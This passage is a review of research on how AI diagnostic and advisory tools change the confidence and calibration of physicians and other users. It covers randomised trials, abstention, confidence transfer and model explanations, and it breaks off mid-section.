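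Qualified physicians had a related problem with rare diseases. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested RaDaR, a language model they had built, with physicians in neurology, internal medicine and paediatrics. They randomly assigned 84 physicians to internet search alone or internet search with RaDaR, and 76 completed the trial. Each physician diagnosed five cases, first with no help and then with their group's tools. Because both groups had a second look at the cases, that alone can't explain the difference between them.

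The groups did about equally badly without help, getting 11.5% and 13.3% of cases right. With their tools, the internet group reached 28.0% and the RaDaR group 49.4%. But when physicians in the RaDaR group were wrong, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 65.9% of cases, compared with 27.1% in the internet group. Combining these percentages shows what happened to all the diagnoses:

| | Internet search | Internet search and RaDaR |
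|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 200 | 180 |
| Right | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Wrong, confidence 4 or 5 | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Wrong, confidence 3 or lower | 52.5% | 17.2% |

For every 100 cases, physicians with RaDaR made about 21 more correct diagnoses, but also about 14 more wrong ones that they felt sure of. They would have had doubts about almost all of the mistakes they avoided.

Chen and colleagues found that both groups had similarly high confidence when they were right. Even if the physicians had been highly confident in every right diagnosis, only about 60% of their confident diagnoses would have been right in either group (56 of 95 with internet search alone and 89 of 149 with RaDaR). A confident diagnosis was therefore about as reliable with RaDaR as without it, but the physicians with RaDaR were confident far more often. They had been right to doubt most of their answers when they had only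 the internet, and with RaDaR their doubts decreased more than their mistakes did.

Chen and colleagues also report that calibration error was higher with RaDaR, at 0.48 compared with 0.39. Those figures depend on how they converted 5-point confidence ratings into numbers to compare with accuracy, whereas the counts of confident mistakes don't. They call the whole confidence analysis exploratory, and it covers only five cases per physician. Still, this is the strongest evidence here that AI advice can cause overconfidence, because the trial was randomised, the participants were practising physicians and the difference was large. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to patients after a confident mistake, which a trial with prepared cases can't measure.

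### The same advice with different effects on confidence

AI help doesn't always make clinicians surer. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, one junior and one senior reader looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without AI, and neither showed a significant change in confidence. Two readers are too few to show that the software had no effect on confidence.

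The circumstances in which clinicians get the advice can make a large difference. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) gave 96 licensed physicians ten written cases and advice from GPT-5.2. The physicians were in four groups, which differed only in what they read about who was responsible for the diagnosis.

Physicians who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were right in 49.6% of cases, compared with 59.2% in a control group. The gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.383, compared with 0.150 in the control group (zero would mean that confidence matched accuracy). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no significant difference to either measure. Physicians who were reminded of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed did best, with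 71.7% of cases right and a gap of 0.040.

Liu and Wu suggest that people who share responsibility may check the advice less carefully, though they didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt. The figure of 0.040 also looks too good. With only ten cases each, even perfectly calibrated physicians would be off by about 0.1 on average by chance, so gaps in opposite directions probably cancelled out across the group. The difference of more than 0.2 between equal responsibility and the control group is harder to dismiss.

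Every physician in the experiment saw AI advice, so the results can't show whether the advice raised or lowered overconfidence. The procedure would also have missed the kind of reassurance that seems to have affected the residents in Craiova, because physicians whose diagnosis matched the AI's went on to the next case without rating their confidence again.

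## When the AI disagrees, is wrong or gives no advice

When an AI contradicts a clinician, the clinician's confidence should usually fall by more than it would have risen if the AI had agreed. Cîrlig and colleagues found that the residents in Craiova seldom lowered their confidence, but the software may rarely have contradicted them. Researchers can only tell whether clinicians take disagreement seriously if they report confidence separately for cases where the AI agreed and cases where it didn't, and few clinician studies do this.

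Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, studied twelve board-certified dermatologists in Germany. Each dermatologist judged whether each of 100 images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, and rated their confidence from 0 (very uncertain) to 10 (very certain). Later they judged the same images again while seeing their own earlier answer, a program's diagnosis and the program's confidence in it. They knew that the program was right about 80% of the time.

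In the study by Maron and colleagues, dermatologists' average confidence rose from 67% to 79% when the program agreed with them and fell from 62% to 44% when it disagreed. The program agreed on 63% of the images, so the rises and falls nearly cancelled out, and overall confidence went up by only about two points. Unlike the residents in Craiova, these dermatologists became more accurate, improving from 65.0% to 73.6%, without becoming much more confident.

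The dermatologists' confidence may still have fallen too little. They switched to the program's answer in 43% of disagreements, and the published percentages imply that their final answers were then right about half the time, no better than chance. Someone who knew this would have chosen a confidence rating near 0. The average was about 4.4, though a dermatologist might use a 4 for an answer that is little more than a guess.

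Splitting the images by who was right at first shows whether confidence fell in the right cases:

| First diagnosis | Share of images | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 67.9% | 80.3% |
| Only the dermatologist right | 10% | 63.2% | 47.9% |
| Only the program right | 27% | 60.8% | 46.0% |
| Both wrong | 8% | 62.3% | 69.8% |

Dermatologists' confidence fell by about 15 points after the program disagreed with them, whether their first answer was right or wrong. The later ratings apply to their final answer, which was sometimes the program's. Some loss of confidence made sense in both cases, since the program was right in nearly three quarters of disagreements. But the dermatologists could have done better by paying more attention to the program's displayed confidence, which averaged 65% when only the program was right and 33% when only the dermatologist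 was.

When the dermatologists and the program were both wrong, the dermatologists became more confident in their mistakes, and they had no obvious way to avoid this. Even so, their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. Without the program, they were 6.5 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and with it the gap was 19.5 points.

The study was small, and all twelve dermatologists were coauthors. They didn't take a second look without the program, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

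### Telling good advice from bad

In a larger study, endoscopists followed correct advice more than wrong advice. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), 21 endoscopists, about half of them experts, diagnosed 504 growths in colonoscopy videos. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same growths again with a program's diagnosis on the screen. When the program was right, the odds that an endoscopist was right were about 3.5 times as high as before. When it was wrong, the odds fell by nearly half. The endoscopists' overall accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%.

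The endoscopists reported very high confidence in 29% of their diagnoses with the program, up from 21% without it. These diagnoses were right slightly more often (88% compared with 85%), so the extra confidence doesn't seem to have been misplaced. Diagnoses with very low confidence were right 54% of the time, down from 64%, though the endoscopists seldom chose that rating. Their confidence therefore tracked their accuracy more closely with the program, whereas the medical students' confidence stopped tracking their accuracy when they used ChatGPT. The main results don't separate the endoscopists' confidence when the program agreed with them from their confidence when it disagreed.

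High initial confidence made the endoscopists only somewhat less likely to change their diagnosis when the program disagreed. They switched to the program's diagnosis in 74% of cases where their confidence had been low and 60% of cases where it had been very high. Wrong advice reduced experts' accuracy more than non-experts'. Reverberi and colleagues attribute this to caution, because the experts were more willing to accept a false warning that a growth was precancerous.

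People who switch to a wrong answer may also become surer of it. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, had 22 endoscopists look for early cancer and precancerous changes in 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes. The endoscopists rated their confidence from 0 to 9. When they replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one, their average confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.2. When they replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one, it rose from 2.8 to 3.8. The second rise was based on only 31 changes and was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that confidence changed differently after a bad switch than after a good one.

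Distrusting a bad AI risk estimate may not be enough to prevent mistakes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which 20 radiology residents judged invented breast-imaging cases. Their median rating of trust in the AI's risk estimate was 2 when the estimate was discordant and 4 when it was concordant. They still recommended the right next step less often in the discordant cases (67.3%) than in the concordant ones (84.0%). Nearly all of this difference came from residents early in their training, while advanced residents were right about 90% of the time in both kinds of case.

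Experts may be less accurate when the AI is wrong because those cases are harder, even if the AI doesn't mislead them. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed chest X-rays to 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. The physicians diagnosed 64% of the images correctly when they saw a correct AI diagnosis and 27% when they saw a wrong one. Solomon and colleagues take this kind of gap as a sign that physicians trust AI too much. But without AI, physicians also did worse on the images the AI got wrong, diagnosing 24% of them correctly compared with 45% of the others. Those images were harder for people too, and the wrong AI diagnoses seem to have done little further harm.

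### When results contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether prompt feedback on how cases turn out limits the influence of a faulty AI. Its two experiments involved 223 people who said they were physicians, recruited through an online survey platform. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. Labels supposedly from an AI marked half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

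The labels were wrong in both experiments, because the drug worked equally well whatever a patient's label. In the experiment with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. Vinas and colleagues defined the drug's effectiveness as the difference between these rates, so the correct rating was 50 out of 100 for both groups. The physicians' average ratings were 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51.0 for the others. In the experiment with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0, but the average ratings were 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

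The physicians' own choices partly explain why the results didn't correct them. In the experiment with the effective drug, they treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive, leaving only about three of the 30 untreated, so they had little idea how these patients would have done without the drug. They treated only 56% of the patients labelled less sensitive. Because the drug worked, about 19 of the patients labelled highly sensitive would have recovered, compared with 14 of the others, which made the labels look right.

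The ratings for patients labelled highly sensitive were also close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. Many physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. This mistake would have been easier to avoid with the useless drug, because physicians left an average of about 19 of the 30 patients labelled as having low sensitivity untreated and could have noticed that they recovered as often as treated patients.

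Neither experiment measured the physicians' confidence in their own judgments. A rating of 69.5 expresses a belief about the drug, which a physician might hold firmly or tentatively. In the experiment with the effective drug, the physicians rated the reliability of the AI's labels at an average of 3.65 out of 5. This rating measures trust in the labels, and Vinas and colleagues found no link between it and how closely the physicians' treatment choices followed them.

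It was reasonable for the physicians to rely on the labels at first, since they knew nothing else about the disease. The experiments had no group without labels, or with labels from another source, so they can't show that AI has a special influence. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 among anonymous internet users. Their study also used patient labels, but didn't explicitly attribute them to an AI. Medical training doesn't seem to have removed the effect, but physicians might be more sceptical about a drug and a disease they know.

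Chong and colleagues found in 2022 that people became less confident in themselves after negative feedback on errors they had made jointly with an AI, even when the AI's declining performance had caused the errors. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation learns little about their own judgment from the result, because their first answer may have been right. If they blame themselves anyway, they may rely even more on an AI that is getting worse.

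To assign blame correctly, people need to know whether their own first answer was right as well as whether the final one was. This requires a record of the first answer, which they won't have if they see the AI's output from the start.

### When the AI withholds its advice

Some systems are designed to withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction or abstention. How much a missing recommendation should change a person's confidence depends on why it is missing. Suppose the expert from the earlier example, who is right in 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, can't tell them apart and reports 75% confidence every time. Their confidence should fall to 60% when advice is missing if the AI withholds it only on hard cases, but stay at 75% if the AI withholds it at random.

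In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether clinicians who know that an AI has hidden its prediction make the same decisions they would have made alone. The 259 participants, who included physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, each assessed nine hospital patients who were short of breath, the first three without AI and the other six with it. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing, and chose treatments.

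The researchers picked 28 predictions that were nearly all wrong. One randomly chosen group of clinicians saw these predictions, while the other instead saw a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. Both groups saw the AI's remaining predictions. On the 28 judgments, clinicians were right 66% of the time without AI, 56% with the inaccurate predictions and 64% with the deferral message.

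Hiding the predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians made different mistakes than they did without AI. They missed 46% of the conditions that were present, compared with 39% without AI, and wrongly diagnosed 21% of those that were absent, compared with 27%. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the clinicians also more often failed to give needed treatments, and that increase was statistically significant.

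Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had confirmed they understood what the message meant. Clinicians do sometimes feel reassured when an AI flags nothing. In a survey of 56 users of a fracture-detection tool, reported in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, 54 said the tool made them more confident when it detected a fracture, and 32 said it made them more confident in ruling one out when it detected none. That differs from a missing prediction, though, because a tool that finds no fracture has still given an answer.

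Jabbour and colleagues report how difficult the clinicians found each case, but not how confident they were. On a scale from 1 to 4, average difficulty was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with the inaccurate predictions and 1.27 when these were hidden. The clinicians may have become less sure of their answers too, but people can find a case difficult and still be confident in their answer. The recovery in accuracy is close to a best case, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong. A real system could not identify these with certainty, so it would hide some correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

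Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, did measure confidence, though not among professionals. They gave 455 online participants eight personal finance decisions. For each, participants chose an answer, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. One group always received advice. For the other group, the AI withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions. These participants had read that the AI would give advice only when its input was likely to help.

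Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among participants who rated their own financial skills highly, 53.3% accepted it in the group that had experienced abstentions, compared with 38.2% in the other group. Wolczynski and colleagues call these participants experts, although they had no professional qualification. The remaining participants accepted advice slightly less often after abstentions (68.1%) than without them (73.4%).

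The abstentions had no detectable effect on participants' confidence in their own first answers to these last two decisions. The estimated effect was about one point out of 100, but the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about nine points either way, so a moderate change is still possible. Participants didn't rate their confidence again after seeing the AI's response, so the experiment can't show whether getting no recommendation made them doubt the answer they had just given.

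If confidence didn't change, something else must have made the self-rated experts more receptive to advice. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that abstentions spared them the effort of weighing recommendations. The self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but in the statistical analysis the lower effort explained only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The group that always received advice also saw about three disagreements with the AI during the first six decisions, compared with one in the abstention group. Wolczynski and colleagues found no evidence that these disagreements had made people less receptive to the AI's advice, but only 55 self-rated experts were in the group that always received it.

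In Roser and colleagues' study of Barrett's oesophagus, endoscopists became less confident when they lost the AI's help, but their accuracy did not fall. They watched half the videos first without AI and then with it, and the other half in the opposite order. Confidence was higher with the AI in both orders, so watching a video a second time can't explain the difference. The endoscopists may have remembered what the AI had marked, which would have kept their accuracy up, but in that case they had little reason to become less sure of their answers.

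## How an AI's stated confidence passes to its user

Those endoscopists became less sure of themselves when they lost the AI's help, but people may also keep some of an AI's confidence after they stop using it. Li and colleagues tested this in their income-prediction experiment with 270 online participants in the United States, who weren't chosen for expertise. Participants read profiles from a census dataset, each listing eight facts such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They used a single slider to give both their prediction and their confidence, from 51% to 100%.

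The three stages (alone, with an AI and alone again) each had 40 new profiles. Li and colleagues chose the profiles for the second stage so that the AI was right on 32 of the 40 (80%) and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's, so the AI's confidence on one profile could affect theirs only on later profiles.

Li and colleagues measured the gap between each participant's average confidence and 80.4%. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations smaller in the middle stage than in the first (d = −0.42). In the last stage, without the AI, it was still smaller than in the first (d = −0.30). These effects are modest, probably a few percentage points on the slider. Participants' own accuracy averaged about 64% and did not change.

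Half the participants learned after every prediction whether it was right, and this feedback weakened the effect. With feedback, the shift in the middle stage was −0.32 instead of −0.53, and in the last stage participants were no longer significantly closer to the AI's confidence level than at the start. The AI's role made no significant difference. It advised some participants and acted as a peer to others, with the more confident of the two deciding the joint answer. A third group only watched the AI decide.

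The experiment gives weaker evidence that the AI's confidence caused the change. In the middle stage, 245 of the 270 participants were less confident than the AI, so anything that made people surer, including practice, would have looked like movement towards the AI. Li and colleagues point out that some participants who started above the AI's level came down, but people with unusually high confidence in one stage tend to be closer to average in the next anyway. Everyone used the same, nearly calibrated AI, so the experiment can't show how a more or less confident one would have affected them, although Koch describes it as a "high-confidence AI" and calls the transfer of confidence robust.

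### A calibrated AI and a miscalibrated user

Suppose someone is right 64% of the time, like the average participant, and is 70% confident in every answer. After working with the AI, say their confidence in every answer is 78%, which is probably a bigger shift than most participants showed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Confidence | 70% | 78% |
| Overconfidence | 6 points | 14 points |
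| ECE | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Brier score | 0.234 | 0.250 |

This person would get a Brier score of 0.250 by answering every question with 50% confidence. The AI's 80% confidence was about right for its own answers, but it is much too high for the answers of someone who is right 64% of the time.

In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made most participants' calibration worse. The same shift would help others. Someone who is 64% accurate and 90% confident would become better calibrated by coming down to 80%. An underconfident person's calibration would improve until their confidence matched their accuracy, then worsen if their confidence kept rising.

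Li and colleagues support this with a strong correlation. Among those 201 people, the smaller the gap between a person's confidence and the AI's, the higher their expected calibration error (ECE), holding accuracy constant (r = −0.80). But arithmetic alone nearly guarantees this result. If two people are equally accurate and both are overconfident, the one nearer to the AI's higher confidence is more overconfident, whether or not the AI influenced either of them. The better evidence is that people's confidence changed while their accuracy stayed the same.

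Inflated confidence can also make joint decisions less accurate. In the peer role, the more confident party decides. If the AI's stated confidence follows a bell curve with the average and spread in the experiment, a person who always reports 70% confidence would overrule the AI on about 14% of questions. At 78%, they would overrule it on about 40%. On the additional questions, the person's answers, which are right 64% of the time, would replace AI answers that are right about 74% of the time, lowering joint accuracy by nearly three percentage points.

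In the experiment, participants in the peer role with a higher ECE had lower joint accuracy (r = −0.43). The link was weaker when the AI was an adviser (r = −0.22). In that setting, people with a higher ECE more often stuck with a wrong answer when the AI was right, but overrelied on it less when it was wrong. Neither correlation proves that miscalibration lowered joint accuracy. If two overconfident people report the same confidence, the less accurate one has the higher ECE and would tend to make worse joint decisions anyway.

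Participants who had the AI as an adviser also rated their confidence in their final answer, after seeing its prediction. Their average confidence was then only 3.0 points from the AI's, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. This shift is less of a concern because their final answers matched the AI's 88% of the time, so those answers were probably close to 80% accurate too.

### Imitating a partner

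Li and colleagues think that people imitate an AI's confidence as they do a human partner's. Pescetelli and Yeung (2022), in *Benefits of spontaneous confidence alignment between dyad members*, found that two partners' average confidence levels moved closer together. According to Li and colleagues, this happened even though the partners only saw each other's answers and confidence and didn't have to make joint decisions, and it could persist when they later worked alone. *Metacognitive Confidence and Communication in Dyadic Decision-Making*, a thesis, also found alignment, both in pairs who talked and in pairs who only saw each other's ratings. Alignment predicted gains in accuracy only in the pairs who just saw the ratings.

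Matching each other's confidence makes sense when two people are equally good at a task. If one habitually says 90% where the other says 70%, the first will win most of their disagreements without being right more often. A shared scale lets the pair go with whoever is surer on a particular question. But when one partner is much more accurate, the difference in their average confidence is useful information, and matching removes it.

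It's unclear whether people who match a partner's confidence feel surer or just report higher numbers. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung (2025), in *Normative and informational confidence matching*, used people's search for further information as a sign of their private confidence. Without feedback, participants matched their partner's confidence and changed how they sought information, so their private confidence seems to have changed too. With feedback and a rule for joint decisions, they matched the partner's ratings but sought information as before. Li and colleagues recorded only the confidence participants reported on a slider. The effect lasted into a stage with no partner to coordinate with, which suggests a private change, but participants may also have got used to putting the slider in a certain place.

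Participants could also have reached the AI's level without imitating anything. Those who had the AI as an adviser gave the same first answer as the AI on about 69% of profiles. Suppose one of them took the AI to be right 80% of the time and assumed that its errors were independent of their own. If a is their own accuracy, they should expect to agree with the AI this often:

0.80 × a + 0.20 × (1 − a) = 0.69

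The solution is a = 82%, very close to the AI's level and far above the 64% they actually achieved. This is the same mistake about shared errors as in the fracture example. Few participants will have done this calculation, but a vague impression that the AI is usually right and usually agrees with them also raises their estimate of their own accuracy. Feedback would weaken this effect too, since people would learn how often they are right.

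A study could separate the two explanations by having the AI give the same answers with a stated confidence of 70%. People who imitate the AI's confidence would move towards 70%. People who judge their own accuracy by how often the AI agrees with them would become even more confident, because they would have to be right almost every time for an AI with 70% accuracy to agree with them on 69% of profiles.

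### Showing or hiding the AI's confidence

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a control group, which the income study lacked. The analysis covered 1,161 online participants, who each answered ten yes-or-no questions that required reasoning from facts. Payment rewarded honest reports of confidence. After giving a first answer, the control group could revise it without new information. A second group saw a language model's answer, and a third saw both the answer and the model's stated confidence.

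| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second look alone | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| AI's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% |

Compared with the change in the control group, seeing the AI's answer alone raised people's confidence by about 10 points and their accuracy by about 6. Seeing the answer with the AI's stated confidence raised confidence by about 15 points and accuracy by about 7. The stated confidence therefore made people roughly five points more confident, with no significant gain in accuracy. People who saw it ended up overconfident by nearly 15 points.

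The three 2024 models that Sun and colleagues used were badly overconfident. On these questions, their stated confidence averaged about 92%, but they were right about 70% of the time. Even when a model's confidence was between 80% and 90%, which was low for these models, participants who saw it became no more accurate, and their overconfidence rose by 16 points relative to the control group. Nearly all of the influence was on answers that participants had been unsure about, and the AI changed little where their initial confidence was above the median.

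This is better evidence than the income experiment that stated confidence affects people, but it concerns their assisted answers, which were often the AI's. The results for their unaided answers give less support to Li and colleagues. The rounds seem to have alternated between a first answer and the AI's output, so participants could have picked up the models' confidence along the way. Yet those who saw the models' confidence averaged 68.5% confidence in their first answers, almost the same as the control group's 68.1%. Ten questions may be too few for confidence to drift, and a difference of a point or two would be hard to detect.

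Confidence expressed in words may work differently. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment in which 304 online participants rated factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. The researchers kept the content the same but made the wording hesitant, neutral or emphatic (for example, "undoubtedly"). A moderate tone moved people's beliefs towards the AI's position, while overly definitive language could discourage them from changing their minds.

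### Learning what the AI's numbers mean

People can learn to discount an overconfident AI if they find out quickly when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 online participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour an AI judged to have the most dots and how confident it said it was. They decided whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by working out how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy.

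The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the task. In the standard version, the best strategy was to accept its judgment when its confidence was above 50%. The cut-off was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. In the reversed version, the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

| AI's confidence | Correct decisions, trials 1–10 | Correct decisions, trials 41–50 |
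|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants did as well with the overconfident and underconfident AIs as with the standard one. But 44% of participants failed to learn the reversed signal, compared with under 15% in each of the other versions.

Li and Steyvers modelled what people believed about the AI with a simple equation:

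log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

Here b is a person's baseline trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Both change after each piece of feedback. With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and w rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. When the AI stated 60% confidence, a participant with these average values would at first have put its chance of being right at about 70%. After 50 trials, they would have put that chance at about a third, which was still too high because the overconfident AI was almost never right when it stated 60%. Most participants who failed to learn the reversed signal ended up largely ignoring the AI's confidence.

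These were easy conditions for learning. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, and a real AI's mistakes rarely follow such a clear pattern. Doctors may also wait weeks for a result, or never get one. Miscalibration that people don't correct for can also do harm when the AI is underconfident. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people disregarded more of an underconfident AI's advice and so gained less accuracy from it.

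Learning to interpret the AI's confidence also wouldn't solve the problem in the income experiment, because that AI was already close to calibrated. The problem was that participants didn't have a good idea of their own accuracy, and Li and Steyvers didn't ask how confident participants were in answers of their own. Li and colleagues suggest giving overconfident people a less confident AI, but they didn't test one.

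### Little evidence from professionals

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-stage experiment with professionals, who may have a firmer sense of how good they are at their work. Studies that show clinicians an AI's confidence often don't measure how sure the clinicians are of their own diagnoses. For example, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), on breast cancer, asked participants how much they trusted the AI and agreed with its suggestions. An experiment described in the next section found that showing dermatologists the AI's confidence had only a small effect on their own.

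Agarwal and colleagues' study of radiologists comes closest to testing whether an AI's influence lasts. The AI gave a probability of disease, which improved the radiologists' diagnoses when it was close to 0% or 100% but made them worse when the prediction was uncertain. Some of the radiologists assessed the same patients in several sessions at least two weeks apart. Their own probabilities moved towards the AI's when they could see its prediction, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. This suggests that the AI's prediction for a patient had no lasting effect on how they assessed that patient, but they could still have become surer of their readings in general.

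## What seeing the model's explanation does to confidence

Developers can also show users why an AI reached its conclusion. A program that labels a photographed mole as melanoma might add a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result, or name the features it detected, such as black dots at the mole's edge. It might show similar past cases, or use a language model to explain the reasons in a few sentences. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes heat maps as the usual kind of explanation in medical imaging and notes that written explanations are becoming more common.

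Researchers disagree about what a model's explanations do. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) frames the question as whether they help clinicians evaluate recommendations critically or encourage inappropriate reliance. If clinicians use an explanation to check a recommendation, their confidence should better match whether the recommendation is right. But an explanation might just make any recommendation seem better supported. Heath and Gonzalez suggested that people become more confident when they build a case for their answer, and an explanation gives them a ready-made case.

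### How much an explanation should change confidence

An explanation can help someone check a verdict only if explanations of right verdicts tend to look different from explanations of wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(convincing | verdict right) / P(convincing | verdict wrong)

Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases and an expert always adopts its verdict. The table compares an informative explanation with one that looks equally convincing whether the verdict is right or wrong.

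| | Informative | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Looks convincing when the verdict is right | 80% | 80% |
| Looks convincing when the verdict is wrong | 40% | 80% |
| Justified confidence if it looks convincing | 89% | 80% |
| Justified confidence if it doesn't | 57% | 80% |
| Average justified confidence | 80% | 80% |

The average stays at 80% in both columns because the expert's answers haven't changed.

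To find out which of these happens, researchers would need to compare the confidence of people who see a verdict and its explanation with that of people who see only the verdict, separately for right and wrong verdicts. The explanation should raise confidence more for right verdicts if people are checking, and about equally for both if they only feel better supported.

Studies of explanations need a comparison group that sees only the AI's verdict, because the verdict alone can make confidence a better guide to accuracy, as it seems to have done for the dermatologists in Maron and colleagues' study. Researchers should also sort cases by whether the AI was right rather than whether the person was. Explanations change people's answers, so if cases were sorted by the person's accuracy, the wrong answers in the two groups would come from different cases.

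### Surer dermatologists, similar accuracy

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large experiment with 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists or trainee dermatologists. Each clinician judged 15 images of skin lesions three times, at least two weeks apart, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis (melanoma or harmless mole), and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named the features the AI had found and outlined the relevant areas of the image. The AI based its diagnosis on these features, and diagnosed melanoma only when it found at least two signs of it.

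| | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose when they saw the AI's diagnosis. Adding the explanation made no significant further difference (p = .34): 52 clinicians did better with the explanation than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

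Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised confidence by 12.25%, but their published average ratings for each phase imply a rise of only about 3.5%, or a quarter of a point. The larger figure is probably an average of the percentage changes for individual images, which exaggerates rises from low ratings. For example, if one rating rises from 4 to 8 and another falls from 8 to 4, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although the average rating is still 6.

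Practice may explain part of this small rise. In the last phase, the clinicians judged the same images for the third time, in the same order, and there was no comparison group that did this without seeing the model's explanations.

The clinicians agreed with the AI significantly more often when they saw explanations. Their agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points, though this could be due to chance (p = .126). Because the AI was right on about 81% of the images, agreement with correct diagnoses appears to have risen by only about two points. If clinicians had been using the explanations to catch mistakes, their agreement with wrong diagnoses should have fallen.

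The explanations also showed whether the AI had strong or weak evidence for each feature. The clinicians' confidence averaged 7.82 when the AI had strong evidence for at least one feature and 7.69 when it had strong evidence for none. But their confidence on the same two sets of images had already differed slightly in the previous phase (7.54 and 7.47), before they could see this information, so showing the AI's confidence seems to have widened the gap by only about 0.06 points. The stated percentages in Sun and colleagues' experiment had a larger effect, but their participants weren't professionals.

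Chanda and colleagues also looked at whether clinicians trusted the AI more when its reasons matched their own. When working alone, the clinicians had picked features from the same list the AI used. When a clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, the clinician tended to trust the AI more if it named the same features (a correlation of 0.23). For harmless moles, the correlation was slightly negative.

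A match between the AI's explanation and the clinician's own reasons is reassuring because it suggests that the AI was responding to the lesion and not to a ruler or pen mark in the photograph. But it also suggests that the AI relied on evidence the clinician already had. Shared evidence means a larger overlap, λ, in Kong and colleagues' formula, so the AI's agreement should add less to the clinician's confidence. Chanda and colleagues tested whether a match was linked to trust, not confidence, so their result doesn't show whether clinicians counted the same features twice.

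### Similar images and heat maps

Heat maps leave more for the user to interpret than named features do. Chanda and colleagues point out that a heat map shows which area of an image influenced the AI's diagnosis but not which features in that area it used. A dermatologist who finds a real sign of melanoma in the highlighted area will tend to assume that the AI used it, and may be wrong.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested explanations that combined heat maps with similar past images. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally do this by taking measurements, so none of the participants had been trained to judge age by eye. They assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

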